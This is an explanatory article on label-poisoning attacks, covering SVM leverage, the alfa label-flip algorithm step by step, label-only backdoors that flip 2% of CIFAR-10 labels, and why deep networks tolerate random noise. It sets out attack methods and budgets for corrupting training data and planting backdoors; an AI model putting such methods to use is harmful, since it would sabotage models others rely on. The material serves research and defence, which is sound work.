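# Does label poisoning still matter for deep learning? What a small share of wrong labels can and cannot do

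## What is label poisoning, and what would it take for it to matter?

Label poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately changes the labels of some training examples without changing the inputs. For example, a photograph of a truck might be relabeled "deer". The attack is a form of data poisoning, which covers any tampering with a model's training data. *BadLabel* (2023) traces the idea to 2010, when Barreno and colleagues labeled harmless emails "spam" to get past a spam filter. A year later, Biggio and colleagues used it against support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest margin they can find. Most of the early work focused on simple models like these and on two-class tasks. Today's image and language systems are deep neural networks, and researchers disagree about how much a few wrong labels can harm them.

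### How a model learns from labels

Supervised training starts from $n$ examples, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input, such as an image, and a label that names its class. The model $f$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters, and turns each input into a probability for every class. A loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit the labels. The usual choice is the cross-entropy,

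$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_\theta(x_i)_{y_i},$$

which is small when the model puts high probability on the label it was given. The true class appears nowhere in this formula. Training rewards agreement with the label on file, right or wrong, and label poisoning depends on exactly that.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step takes a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the parameters a little that way. The learning rate sets how far they move. One full pass over the training set is an epoch. For example, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) trains a ResNet-32, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. With batches of 256, its 200 epochs take about 39,000 steps,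 and each flipped label is used once per epoch, so 200 times in total.

In transfer learning, the developer starts with a network already trained on a large dataset instead of one with random parameters. The developer then either updates the whole network on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning) or leaves it unchanged and trains only a last layer on its outputs, called frozen features.

Linear support vector machines and logistic regression are convex learners, which means any local minimum of their loss is also a global minimum. An attacker can therefore work out fairly precisely where training will end. This is harder for deep networks, because their loss isn't guaranteed to have this property.

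After training, the developer tests the model on data that was not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary, correctly labelled test data. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a workflow in which the developer deploys the model if its clean accuracy is satisfactory.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker picks new labels $z_1, \dots, z_n$, most of them identical to the old ones, and wants the trained model to score high on some goal $G$:

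$$\max_{z}\; G(f_z) \quad \text{where } f_z = \mathrm{Train}\big(\{(x_i, z_i)\}\big) \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq y_i] \le L.$$

The last condition limits the number of labels that differ from the originals to at most $L$, the flip budget. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, pose the problem in this form. Their attacker aims to maximise classification error, and they assume that every flip counts equally towards the budget. The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation is nested in another, because the attacker has to predict what model the learner will produce from a set of flipped labels in order to judge those flips.

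An attacker cannot find the most damaging set of label flips by trying them all, because the number of ways to flip 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels has more than 4,300 digits. Even for a support vector machine, Xiao and colleagues class the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. For non-convex models such as deep networks, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes the best choice of flip as "not clear". Published attacks are therefore approximations, and when one fails, the cause may be a robust model or a poor choice of flips.

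An attacker's budget can be given as a number of flips (1,500) or a share of the data (3%), but neither figure determines how many labels the attacker can choose from. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, split the share into two factors: the fraction of examples whose labels the attacker can reach, and the fraction of those that the attacker may change. An attacker who reaches half of the labels and flips a tenth of those corrupts 5% of the data, the same share as one who reaches a tenth and flips half, but has five times as many labels to choose from.

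### What label poisoning is not

Random label noise also consists of wrong labels, but no attacker chose which examples to mislabel. Tired annotators and ambiguous pictures produce plenty of it. An attacker who flips labels at random produces much the same thing, so careful experiments compare chosen flips with an equal number of random ones to isolate the effect of choosing which labels to flip.

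*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the inputs, or both. Attacks that alter only the inputs are often called "clean-label". *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the term with images altered so slightly that each still looks like its class and seems to have the right label. Label poisoning instead gives a false label to an unaltered input. Anyone who looked at the truck labeled "deer" would spot the error immediately, so the attacker relies on nobody looking through 50,000 pictures.

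Another variant, which *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) calls "label flipping", adds new, wrongly labelled examples to the training set. The original examples keep their correct labels, so results of this kind are relevant to label poisoning but don't measure it directly.

### Three goals and how to measure them

An availability attack is meant to make the model worse on inputs in general. Its effect is measured by how far the model's clean accuracy falls below that of a model trained on the correct labels.

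A targeted attack aims at one input, one class or one group of similar inputs and tries to do so without affecting the rest. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measure target damage and collateral damage separately. An attack on a single input either succeeds or fails. For a group, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) sets a threshold beforehand and counts the attack as successful if at least that share of the group receives the attacker's label.

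A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, appears in the input. If $T$ is the function that stamps the patch on an image, the attack success rate is the share of test images $x$ for which $f(T(x))$ equals the attacker's label. Attackers usually also put the trigger into training images, but Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that changing labels alone can be enough. By flipping 2% of CIFAR-10's labels, they reached a success rate of 99.4% and lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy.

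An attack's success rate should also be compared with how often networks trained on correct labels make the same mistake. Dey and Islam added triggers to test images and showed them to such networks. The networks mistook 0.1% of the trucks for deer but 6.1% of the dogs for cats, because dogs and cats look alike.

One of the two measures can change greatly while the other barely changes. The CIFAR-10 rows in the table below come from Dey and Islam's rerun of the label-only backdoor, with trucks as the source and deer as the attacker's label. The traffic rows come from *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026), which relabelled recordings of trucks as cars and used no trigger.

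| Training labels | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all correct | 92.57% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 3% flipped | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Traffic sounds, all correct | 87.6% | about 0% |
| Traffic sounds, 48 labels flipped | 87.6% | 95.7% |

Someone who checked only the first column would see a loss of three points in one case, which is easy to attribute to ordinary noise, and no loss in the other. The losses are small because an attack that changes the answers for only one class can lower clean accuracy by no more than that class's share of the test set. Trucks make up 2.7% of Dahme's recordings, so a model that gets every truck wrong loses at most 2.7 points. If the attack changes the answer for only one image in a test set of 10,000, the limit is a hundredth of a point. A backdoor need not lower clean accuracy at all, since ordinary test data contain no triggers.

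Dey and Islam's experiment deserves more trust than Dahme's. Its attack figures are averages of three training runs and closely match those Jha and colleagues published, although with a different trigger the rerun reached only 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original. Dahme's preprint gives the number of trucks in the training data as about 182 but includes a run with 192 of them relabelled, which cannot be right. Cars also make up 84.4% of that dataset, so a model that always predicted "car" would score nearly as well as the real one. The arithmetic does not depend on whether the experiment is reliable.

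### Who can change labels, and what they know

Labels often come from people or programs that do not alter the inputs. Jha and colleagues point to crowdsourcing. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the more than 14 million images of ImageNet, and honest workers make enough mistakes that a colluding group's wrong labels could go unnoticed. Xiao and colleagues add users whose feedback trains the system, as in a shared spam filter where anyone with an account can mark a message as spam. Cinà and colleagues give the example of malware detector developers, who may take their labels from an outside service such as VirusTotal. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi list compromised annotation software and insiders who can edit a database's label field.

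An attacker can also poison labels through knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, the student, on the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. An attacker who supplies the teacher supplies every label. Those labels can be probabilities spread over several classes, which gives the attacker finer control than switching a label from one class to another.

The share of labels an attacker can change depends heavily on the channel. A single crowd worker may label a fraction of a percent of the data, whereas a labelling service or a teacher may label all of it. An attack that needs 5% of the labels is therefore out of reach for the crowd worker but easy for the service or the teacher.

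False labels have already caused trouble outside the laboratory. Cinà and colleagues recount how extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. This was not label poisoning in the strict sense, because the extremists submitted the pictures as well as the tags.

Knowledge limits the attacker as much as access does. Zhao and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's design, its parameters and the training data, from grey-box attackers, who know some of this, and black-box attackers, who can only send the model queries and see its answers. Xiao and colleagues assume perfect knowledge because they want to study the worst case. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi assume a still stronger attacker, who reads the parameters during training and chooses again in every round which labels to flip. A crowd worker who hands in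 labels once cannot do this.

An attacker who knows less can train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, on similar data, then choose label flips that damage it and hope they also damage the real model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi outline this approach and expect it to make their attack weaker. Jha and colleagues found that their backdoor still worked without full knowledge of the victim's network or data. Damage by an all-knowing attacker therefore shows that a weakness exists, but a surrogate experiment is needed to show that an ordinary attacker could exploit it.

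### The claim in dispute

The claim under examination runs: a small share of flipped labels hurts convex learners but barely affects deep networks trained on large datasets.

Some researchers disagree. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, call deep models inherently vulnerable to random label noise and more so to noise that an adversary designs. In their tests RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, lost accuracy steadily as the flip budget grew during fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues call deep models "highly susceptible". But part of their case is a well-known experiment in which networks fitted completely random labels without a single training error. That experiment shows that a network can fit any labels, but it doesn't show how much harm is done when 1% of the labels are wrong and the other 99% are right.

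The contrast between convex and deep models is also less clear than the claim suggests. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7.05 points, while a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. A random forest is neither convex nor deep, so neural networks are not the only models that can resist flipped labels. In malware classification, *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a support vector machine and a plain multilayer network were robust, but two image networks were fragile. A third image network trained erratically, probably because it had too little data, which suggests that the robustness described in the claim may depend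 more on large datasets than on depth.

Each goal needs its own test.

- For availability, the claim stands if the best-chosen flips, at a budget of a few percent, cost a convex learner many points and a large-data network hardly more than random flips do. It falls if someone finds flips that cost such a network far more than random ones at the same budget.
- For targeted attacks, clean accuracy settles nothing. The claim needs networks that keep giving the right answer for the chosen input, class or group even when the attacker spends the whole budget there, and a high success rate on a small budget would refute it.
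- For backdoors, triggered inputs would have to receive the attacker's label about as rarely as they do after training on correct labels. The CIFAR-10 rows above already contradict this for a dataset of 50,000 images, which leaves open how the attack fares on much larger ones.

One successful attack disproves a claim of safety in the setting where it worked, but many failed attacks only make the claim more plausible, because a better attack might still succeed. Proving safety requires a certificate, which guarantees that a given prediction cannot change unless more than a stated number of labels are flipped. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) notes that earlier methods gave only incomplete guarantees, and only for smoothed classifiers or ensembles of models.

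## Why can a few flipped labels ruin a support vector machine?

A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives each input a score, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and predicts the class $+1$ if the score is zero or more and $-1$ if it is negative. The boundary between the classes lies where the score is zero. Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

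The first term penalises large weights, which widens the margin between the classes. Each term in the sum is the hinge loss of one training point, and $C$ sets how heavily these losses count. A point has zero loss if its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Otherwise the loss grows linearly, without limit. It is 1 for a point exactly on the boundary, 2 for a score of size 1 with the wrong sign, and 21 for a score of size 20 with the wrong sign. SVMs use this convex loss instead of counting mistakes, which would weight every error equally, because finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general.

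The trained weights have the form $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where each $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$. If a point is on the correct side and beyond the margin, its $\alpha_i$ is zero, and deleting it would not move the boundary. The points with a positive $\alpha_i$ are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. A point on the wrong side has $\alpha_i = C$, the maximum.

So when an attacker flips the label of a point deep inside its own class, the point's influence rises from zero to the maximum the SVM allows, unless the boundary moves far enough to accommodate the false label. The flipped point adds $C x_i$ to the weights, with the wrong sign, so its contribution grows with its distance from the origin. Statisticians call this kind of influence leverage, meaning that a point far from the others can move the whole fit.

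### One flip in twenty

Twenty points on a line are enough to show the effect. Ten negatives lie at −1, nine positives at +1 and one positive at +20. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the penalty on $w$ and minimise the hinge loss alone. With correct labels, $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ put the boundary at 0 and give zero loss.

Now the attacker flips the label at +20, which uses a budget of 5%. The old boundary competes with a flat fit, $w = 0$ and $b = -1$, which gives every input a score of −1:

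| Fit | Ten negatives at −1 | Nine positives at +1 | Flipped point at +20 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old boundary ($w=1$, $b=0$) | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Flat fit ($w=0$, $b=-1$) | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

No other choice of $w$ and $b$ brings the loss below 18, so training ends at the flat fit, and the model labels every point negative. Its accuracy on the true labels drops from 100% to 50%. Another boundary makes only one mistake on the poisoned labels, but that mistake adds 21 to the loss, while the flat fit's nine mistakes add 2 each.

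If the outlier sits at +10 instead, the flipped label's hinge loss at the old boundary is 11. This is less than 18, so the boundary stays where it was and the flip does no harm. The two fits have equal loss when the outlier is at +17. Restoring the penalty on $w$, with $C = 1$, changes neither outcome.

A larger dataset protects the model only if outliers make up a smaller share of it. With 100 negatives at −1, 99 positives at +1 and one outlier, the flat fit has a total loss of 198, so flipping the outlier's label matters only if the outlier lies beyond +197. But if the larger dataset is ten copies of the original twenty points, it contains ten outliers at +20, and an attacker who flips all ten, again 5% of the labels, gets the same result as before.

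Dividing every input by 20 has no effect in this example, because $w$ can grow by the same factor and keep every score the same. The attack depends on how far out the outlier lies relative to the other points, so capping all inputs at +10 would defeat it. With several features and a penalty on $w$, units matter too, because a feature recorded in large numbers needs only a small weight, which the penalty hardly restrains.

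### How an attacker finds the right labels

With one outlier on a line, anyone can see which label to flip. In real data with dozens of features, the attacker has to compute it. For an SVM, Xiao and colleagues write the bilevel problem as

$$\max_{z}\; \frac{1}{2}\|w_z\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f_z(x_i)\big),$$

where $f_z$ is the SVM trained on the labels $z$, and $z$ differs from the true labels $y$ in at most $L$ places. The poisoned labels enter only through training, while the true labels measure the damage.

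Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the most damaging set of 20 label flips among 300 training points by brute force in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012). There were more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, and they stopped the program after it had run for a month on a 12-core workstation. Their approximation, the adversarial label flip attack (alfa), takes about three seconds on a training set of that size.

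Alfa replaces the original problem with an easier one. It searches for labels that the new classifier will fit well and the old classifier fits badly, on the reasoning that a classifier that fits such labels well must be very different from the old one.

1. Train an SVM on the true labels. For each point, record its hinge loss under this old classifier with the label kept, $\xi_i^0$, and with the label flipped, $\xi_i^1$.
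2. Give each point a number $q_i$, where 1 means "flip" and 0 means "keep". Requiring whole numbers would make the problem NP-hard, so let $q_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, with a total of at most $L$.
3. Hold the new classifier fixed and choose the $q_i$ that minimise
$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\big[(\epsilon_i^1 - \epsilon_i^0) - (\xi_i^1 - \xi_i^0)\big],$$
where $\epsilon_i^0$ and $\epsilon_i^1$ are the same two losses under the new classifier. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.
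4. Hold the $q_i$ fixed and retrain the SVM. Every point now enters twice, once with its true label and weight $1-q_i$, and once with the opposite label and weight $q_i$. This is a quadratic program, the same kind of problem as ordinary SVM training.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle, usually after five to ten rounds, then flip the $L$ points with the largest $q_i$.

In the first round, alfa sets the new classifier's losses to zero because that classifier does not exist yet. Step 3 therefore picks the points that the old classifier got right and that lie farthest from its boundary. In the twenty-point example, that is the outlier at +20, because flipping it raises the old classifier's loss by 21, while flipping any other point raises it by 2. Later rounds adjust the choice to how the boundary moves in response to the flips.

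Xiao and colleagues compare alfa with three relatives. Alfa-cr treats labels as continuous numbers and follows the gradient of the damage. Alfa-tilt is designed to rotate the boundary as far as possible. It favours points that the SVM classifies reliably, because they have no influence until their labels change. Correlated clusters builds up sets of flips that do more damage together and checks candidates by retraining, which makes it much slower than the others.

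### How many flips it took

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) used a rule of thumb to generate many candidate sets of flips and kept the set that raised the test error most. They also proposed a defence that corrects the SVM's calculations on the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested this defence a year later and found that it worked against random flips but not against alfa, which is much more likely to flip some labels than others.

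Their main experiment used ten public datasets with two classes each. They trained on 200 examples, tested on 800 and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. They counted how many labels an attacker had to flip before the SVM was wrong half the time. Both classes were equally common in the test set, so an error of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. They compared alfa with flipping the labels of random points, the points nearest to the boundary and the points furthest from it. They also ran each test with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which lets the SVM draw curved boundaries by comparing inputs by how close together they are. The table gives the share of training labels each method needed on three of the ten datasets.

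| Dataset and kernel | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic, linear | 41.5% | 77.4% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| covtype, linear | 37.0% | 74.4% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| dna, linear | 42.5% | 51.6% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| acoustic, RBF | 16.3% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| covtype, RBF | 6.6% | 55.8% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| dna, RBF | 40.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

Flipping points near the boundary is close to useless, as the account of leverage predicts. On linear SVMs, flipping the furthest points needed no more labels than alfa on five of the ten datasets, so most of the damage there seems to come from distance rather than optimisation. Alfa's advantage is clearer with the RBF kernel, which caps the similarity between any two inputs, so a point can't gain influence simply by lying far out. But the kernel also spreads the training points thinly through an infinite-dimensional space,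 where Xiao, Xiao and Eckert suggest a single false label can bend the boundary considerably.

In their follow-up with Biggio and Nelson, Xiao and colleagues trained on 500 examples from each of five datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, alfa and three related attacks raised the error to almost 50%, whereas random flips barely raised it to 30%. This is the clearest evidence that it matters which labels are flipped, although 20% is not a small share. In a smaller test on artificial data with a curved boundary, flipping 20 of 200 labels (10%) raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%.

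*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) tests a greedy attack on a linear classifier with hinge loss. At each step, the attack tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the model each time, and keeps the flip that most harms the model's performance on a separate validation set. Choosing 20 flips among 100 training points takes 1,810 training runs, which is feasible only because the models are tiny. The 20 flips multiplied the test error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, by 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and by 4.5 on spam.

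The same experiment showed a weakness in such attacks. Points far from the boundary usually have neighbours of their own class, so a false label among them is easy to detect. Paudice and colleagues gave each point the majority label of its nearest neighbours before training. With 20% of labels flipped, this returned the error to about its original level on two datasets and close to it on the digits. However, the attacker had not planned for this defence, and one who expected it could flip whole groups of neighbouring points.

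### What a budget of 5% achieved

The attacks do much less damage when they flip only 5% of the labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert repeated their count of the flips needed for 50% error, using training sets of 100, 200 and 300 examples. On linear SVMs, no method reached 50% error on any dataset with less than 17% of the labels flipped. With the RBF kernel and 100 examples, alfa needed to flip 5% or less on five of the ten datasets. With 200 or 300 examples, this was true only on covtype, where the SVM already misclassified more than a third of the test examples with hardly any flips.

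Reaching 50% is a high bar, and flipping 5% of the labels can do real damage without reaching it. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Zhang and Yang in which linear SVMs degraded significantly at 5%, but gives no figure.

The number of flips the attacker needed also grew with the dataset. For linear SVMs, the share of labels that had to be flipped stayed roughly constant. On the acoustic dataset it was 17.1%, 17.3% and 17.4% for 100, 200 and 300 examples, so the number of flips roughly tripled. For RBF SVMs, the share rose. On covtype it went from 1.4% to 2.2% to 3.9%, or from one or two flips to about twelve. In this range, more data never made the attack on covtype or acoustic noticeably easier, but three sizes between 100 and 300 are too few to predict what happens at 50,000.

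### When nobody chooses the flips

A linear model can fail badly even under random noise. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this for boosting methods, which combine simple classifiers into a weighted vote. AdaBoost and many related methods choose the weights by minimising a convex loss. The theorem applies to every convex loss that is smooth, never rises as the score improves, slopes downwards at a score of zero and approaches zero for large correct scores.

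For any such loss and any noise rate $\eta$ below one half, Long and Servedio construct a dataset of four examples in the plane, all of them positive:

- one at $(1, 0)$;
- two at the same place, $(\gamma, -\gamma)$;
- one at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$.

Here $\gamma$ is a small positive number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The rule "positive if the first coordinate is positive" classifies all four examples correctly. Noise then flips the label on a share $\eta$ of each example's copies.

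The wrong copies of $(1, 0)$ lie far from the boundary and give the correct rule a high loss, much like the flipped point at +20. Training reduces this loss by giving the second coordinate more weight than the first. That weight is positive because the second coordinate of the example at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ outweighs the combined $-2\gamma$ of the pair at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$. The boundary rotates so far that the pair ends up on the wrong side, and the classifier gets half the examples wrong. This happens at any noise rate, however low. At 1%, four wrong labels among 400 are enough. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total weight of the vote prevents the failure.

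An experiment in *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) suggests the same cause. After 100 rounds of LogitBoost on a larger version of this problem, the mislabelled examples far from the boundary had large weights, while each example of the kind that ends up misclassified had a small weight.

The theorem is narrower than its common summary, "noise defeats convex losses". For every loss it covers and every noise rate, a bad dataset exists, but Long and Servedio built theirs for the purpose, and the theorem doesn't show how common such datasets are in practice. It covers the logistic loss but not the plain hinge loss, which isn't smooth because it has a corner at a score of 1.

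The convex loss is not enough to cause the failure, either. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) kept the convex loss and the boosting procedure but replaced the linear vote with other models, such as decision trees. On Long and Servedio's data, these learned the best possible predictor at every noise level. Long and Servedio explain that a linear rule forces a choice between many errors with a small loss and a few with a large loss, whereas a model of any shape can lower its confidence at the noisy points and keep the loss from every error small. Mansour and colleagues only consider training on every input that can occur, so their result doesn't cover accuracy on new inputs. It does show that the theorem can't be carried over to deep networks, which also minimise a convex loss of their scores but, unlike a linear layer trained on frozen features, are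 not limited to a linear rule.

### Are convex learners as fragile as the claim assumes?

The claim in dispute takes it for granted that a small share of flipped labels hurts convex learners. A recent comparison seems to support this with much larger training sets than the SVM attacks used. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer trained on 8,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. These are the accuracy losses with 5% of the labels flipped:

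| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.40 points | 1.90 points |
| Linear SVM | 2.75 points | 5.15 points |
| Random forest | 0.55 points | 0.70 points |

But the experiment measured tolerance of random label noise, not of a deliberate attack, because the program picked the images uniformly at random and gave each a random wrong label. A chosen set of 400 flips could do more harm, but this experiment didn't test that. The figures are also rough, since each comes from a single random seed and 2,000 test images. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the linear SVM lost more at 10% (6.60 points) than at 20% (6.00 points). The difference between 2.40 and 2.75 is too small to rank the two linear models.

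Fragility also varies widely between datasets. With 200 training examples, alfa had to flip 17.3% of the labels to reduce a linear SVM to guessing on acoustic and 44.2% on dna, where random flips needed slightly fewer, 42.5%. Both models are linear and convex, so convexity can't explain the difference. The arrangement of the points has to explain it. In the twenty-point example, moving a single outlier from +20 to +10 made a ruinous flip harmless.

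Dataset size also complicates the comparison with deep learning. The experiments with deliberately chosen flips used training sets of 100 to 500 examples, while CIFAR-10's has 50,000. When an SVM loses much of its accuracy in one study and a deep network keeps its accuracy in another, the cause could be the model or the amount of data. To separate the two, a study would need to test an attack as strong as alfa on a linear model trained on tens of thousands of examples, and compare it with the same number of random flips.

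## Why do deep networks stay accurate when many labels are wrong?

A deep network can memorize a completely random set of labels, and it can also learn to read handwritten digits from labels that are barely better than random. These findings, which seem hard to reconcile, come from two experiments published within a year of each other. In both, the wrong labels were chosen at random rather than by an attacker.

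Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label with a random class and trained standard image networks without changing any settings. On CIFAR-10, a small version of the Inception network fitted all 50,000 random labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. The same network scored 85.75% when trained on the correct labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of CIFAR-10's labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

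In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept every correctly labelled image and, for each one, added $\alpha$ randomly labelled images from the same dataset. At $\alpha = 100$, about 11 in every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
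| MNIST | 100 | 4-layer convolutional network | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 101-layer ResNet | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 18-layer ResNet | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

Dilution does less harm than flipping because the number of correct labels never falls. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples hurts accuracy more than adding wrong ones. Their design also prevents a network from memorising every label, since the same image appears many times with conflicting labels and the network can give it only one answer. To test whether this mattered, they put the random labels on different MNIST images and got essentially the same results. They also picked the best learning rate for each noise level, so their results are for well-tuned networks.

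The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues used fully random labels, which the network could only memorise, while Rolnick and colleagues' data always contained a weak but consistent signal. The results leave open why the network learns that signal when it could memorise the errors.

### Random errors average out

Suppose there are $K$ classes, and chance moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, each to one of the other classes with equal probability. Write a label as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 everywhere else. Over many similar images of true class $y$, the average label $\bar z$ has $1-\varepsilon$ in the true position and $\varepsilon/(K-1)$ in each of the others. This is a mixture of the true label and the uniform vector $u$, which has $1/K$ in every position:

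$$\bar z = \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}\Big)\,y \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}\,u.$$

For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the network's output scores is $p - z$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $z$ is the label on file. Averaging the gradient therefore only requires averaging the labels:

$$p - \bar z = \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}\Big)(p - y) \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}(p - u).$$

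The first part is the gradient from correct labels, slightly shrunk. The second pulls all the probabilities towards equality without favouring any wrong class. With ten classes and 5% of labels moved, the first part has a weight of 0.944. The best fit to such labels gives the true class a probability of 95% and every other class about 0.56%, so the network becomes less confident but gives the same answer. The true class remains the most probable until $\varepsilon$ reaches $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes.

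Papers define the noise rate in two ways (Cordeiro and Carneiro, *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, 2020). Some exclude the true class from the random draw, as the derivation above does. Others, such as Zhang and Rolnick, include it, so with ten classes "5% noise" makes only 4.5% of labels wrong. In Rolnick's design, the weight left on the truth is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so moving 5% of labels to other classes is equivalent to adding one random label for every 17 clean ones. The experiments in the table used far more noise than that.

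At $\alpha = 100$, the weight on the true label is only 0.0099, and a batch of 128 images contains on average 1.3 clean ones. This is too little to identify the true label of a single image. If the image appears once with its true label and 100 times with random ones, each class gets about ten random labels, give or take three, so random variation can easily hide the true label's lead of one. Averaging helps when many images share a pattern. With 6,000 clean images of the same digit, about as many as in the full MNIST training set, and 100 random labels for each, the true class leads each wrong class by about 6,000 labels, while chance typically shifts that lead by only about 350.

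It also explains why dataset size matters. The lead grows in proportion to the number of labels, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the number of clean images needed should rise in proportion to $\alpha$. Rolnick and colleagues measured a slightly steeper rise on MNIST, where 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. Larger batches also helped. When they trained directly on the averaged loss, which simulates an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as $\alpha$ grew.

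None of this is specific to deep networks, since the same average applies to logistic regression. A deep network does have the flexibility that a linear rule lacks on Long and Servedio's four-point dataset. But with enough parameters, it can also fit each image's label separately, and then the wrong labels no longer average out.

### Networks learn shared patterns before exceptions

Networks memorise wrong labels late in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on separate validation data peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the wrong ones. The boundaries between classes also grew more complicated, as measured by the share of images whose predicted class could be changed by moving each pixel by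 at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. That share rose sharply once the networks began to fit the wrong labels.

A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), explains the order by how gradients combine. Correctly labelled images of one class push the parameters in similar directions, whereas wrong labels push in conflicting directions and largely cancel early on. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified model with squared loss, where gradient descent removes the error separately along each direction in the data. If a direction has strength $s$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, the share of error left after $t$ steps is

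$$(1 - \eta s)^t.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, ten steps reduce the error along a direction of strength 1 to 0.1% of its starting value, but 95% of the error remains along a direction of strength 0.01. A pattern common to thousands of images is a strong direction, while the peculiarities of one photograph are a weak one. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), networks with several linear layers also learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first and memorise noise late.

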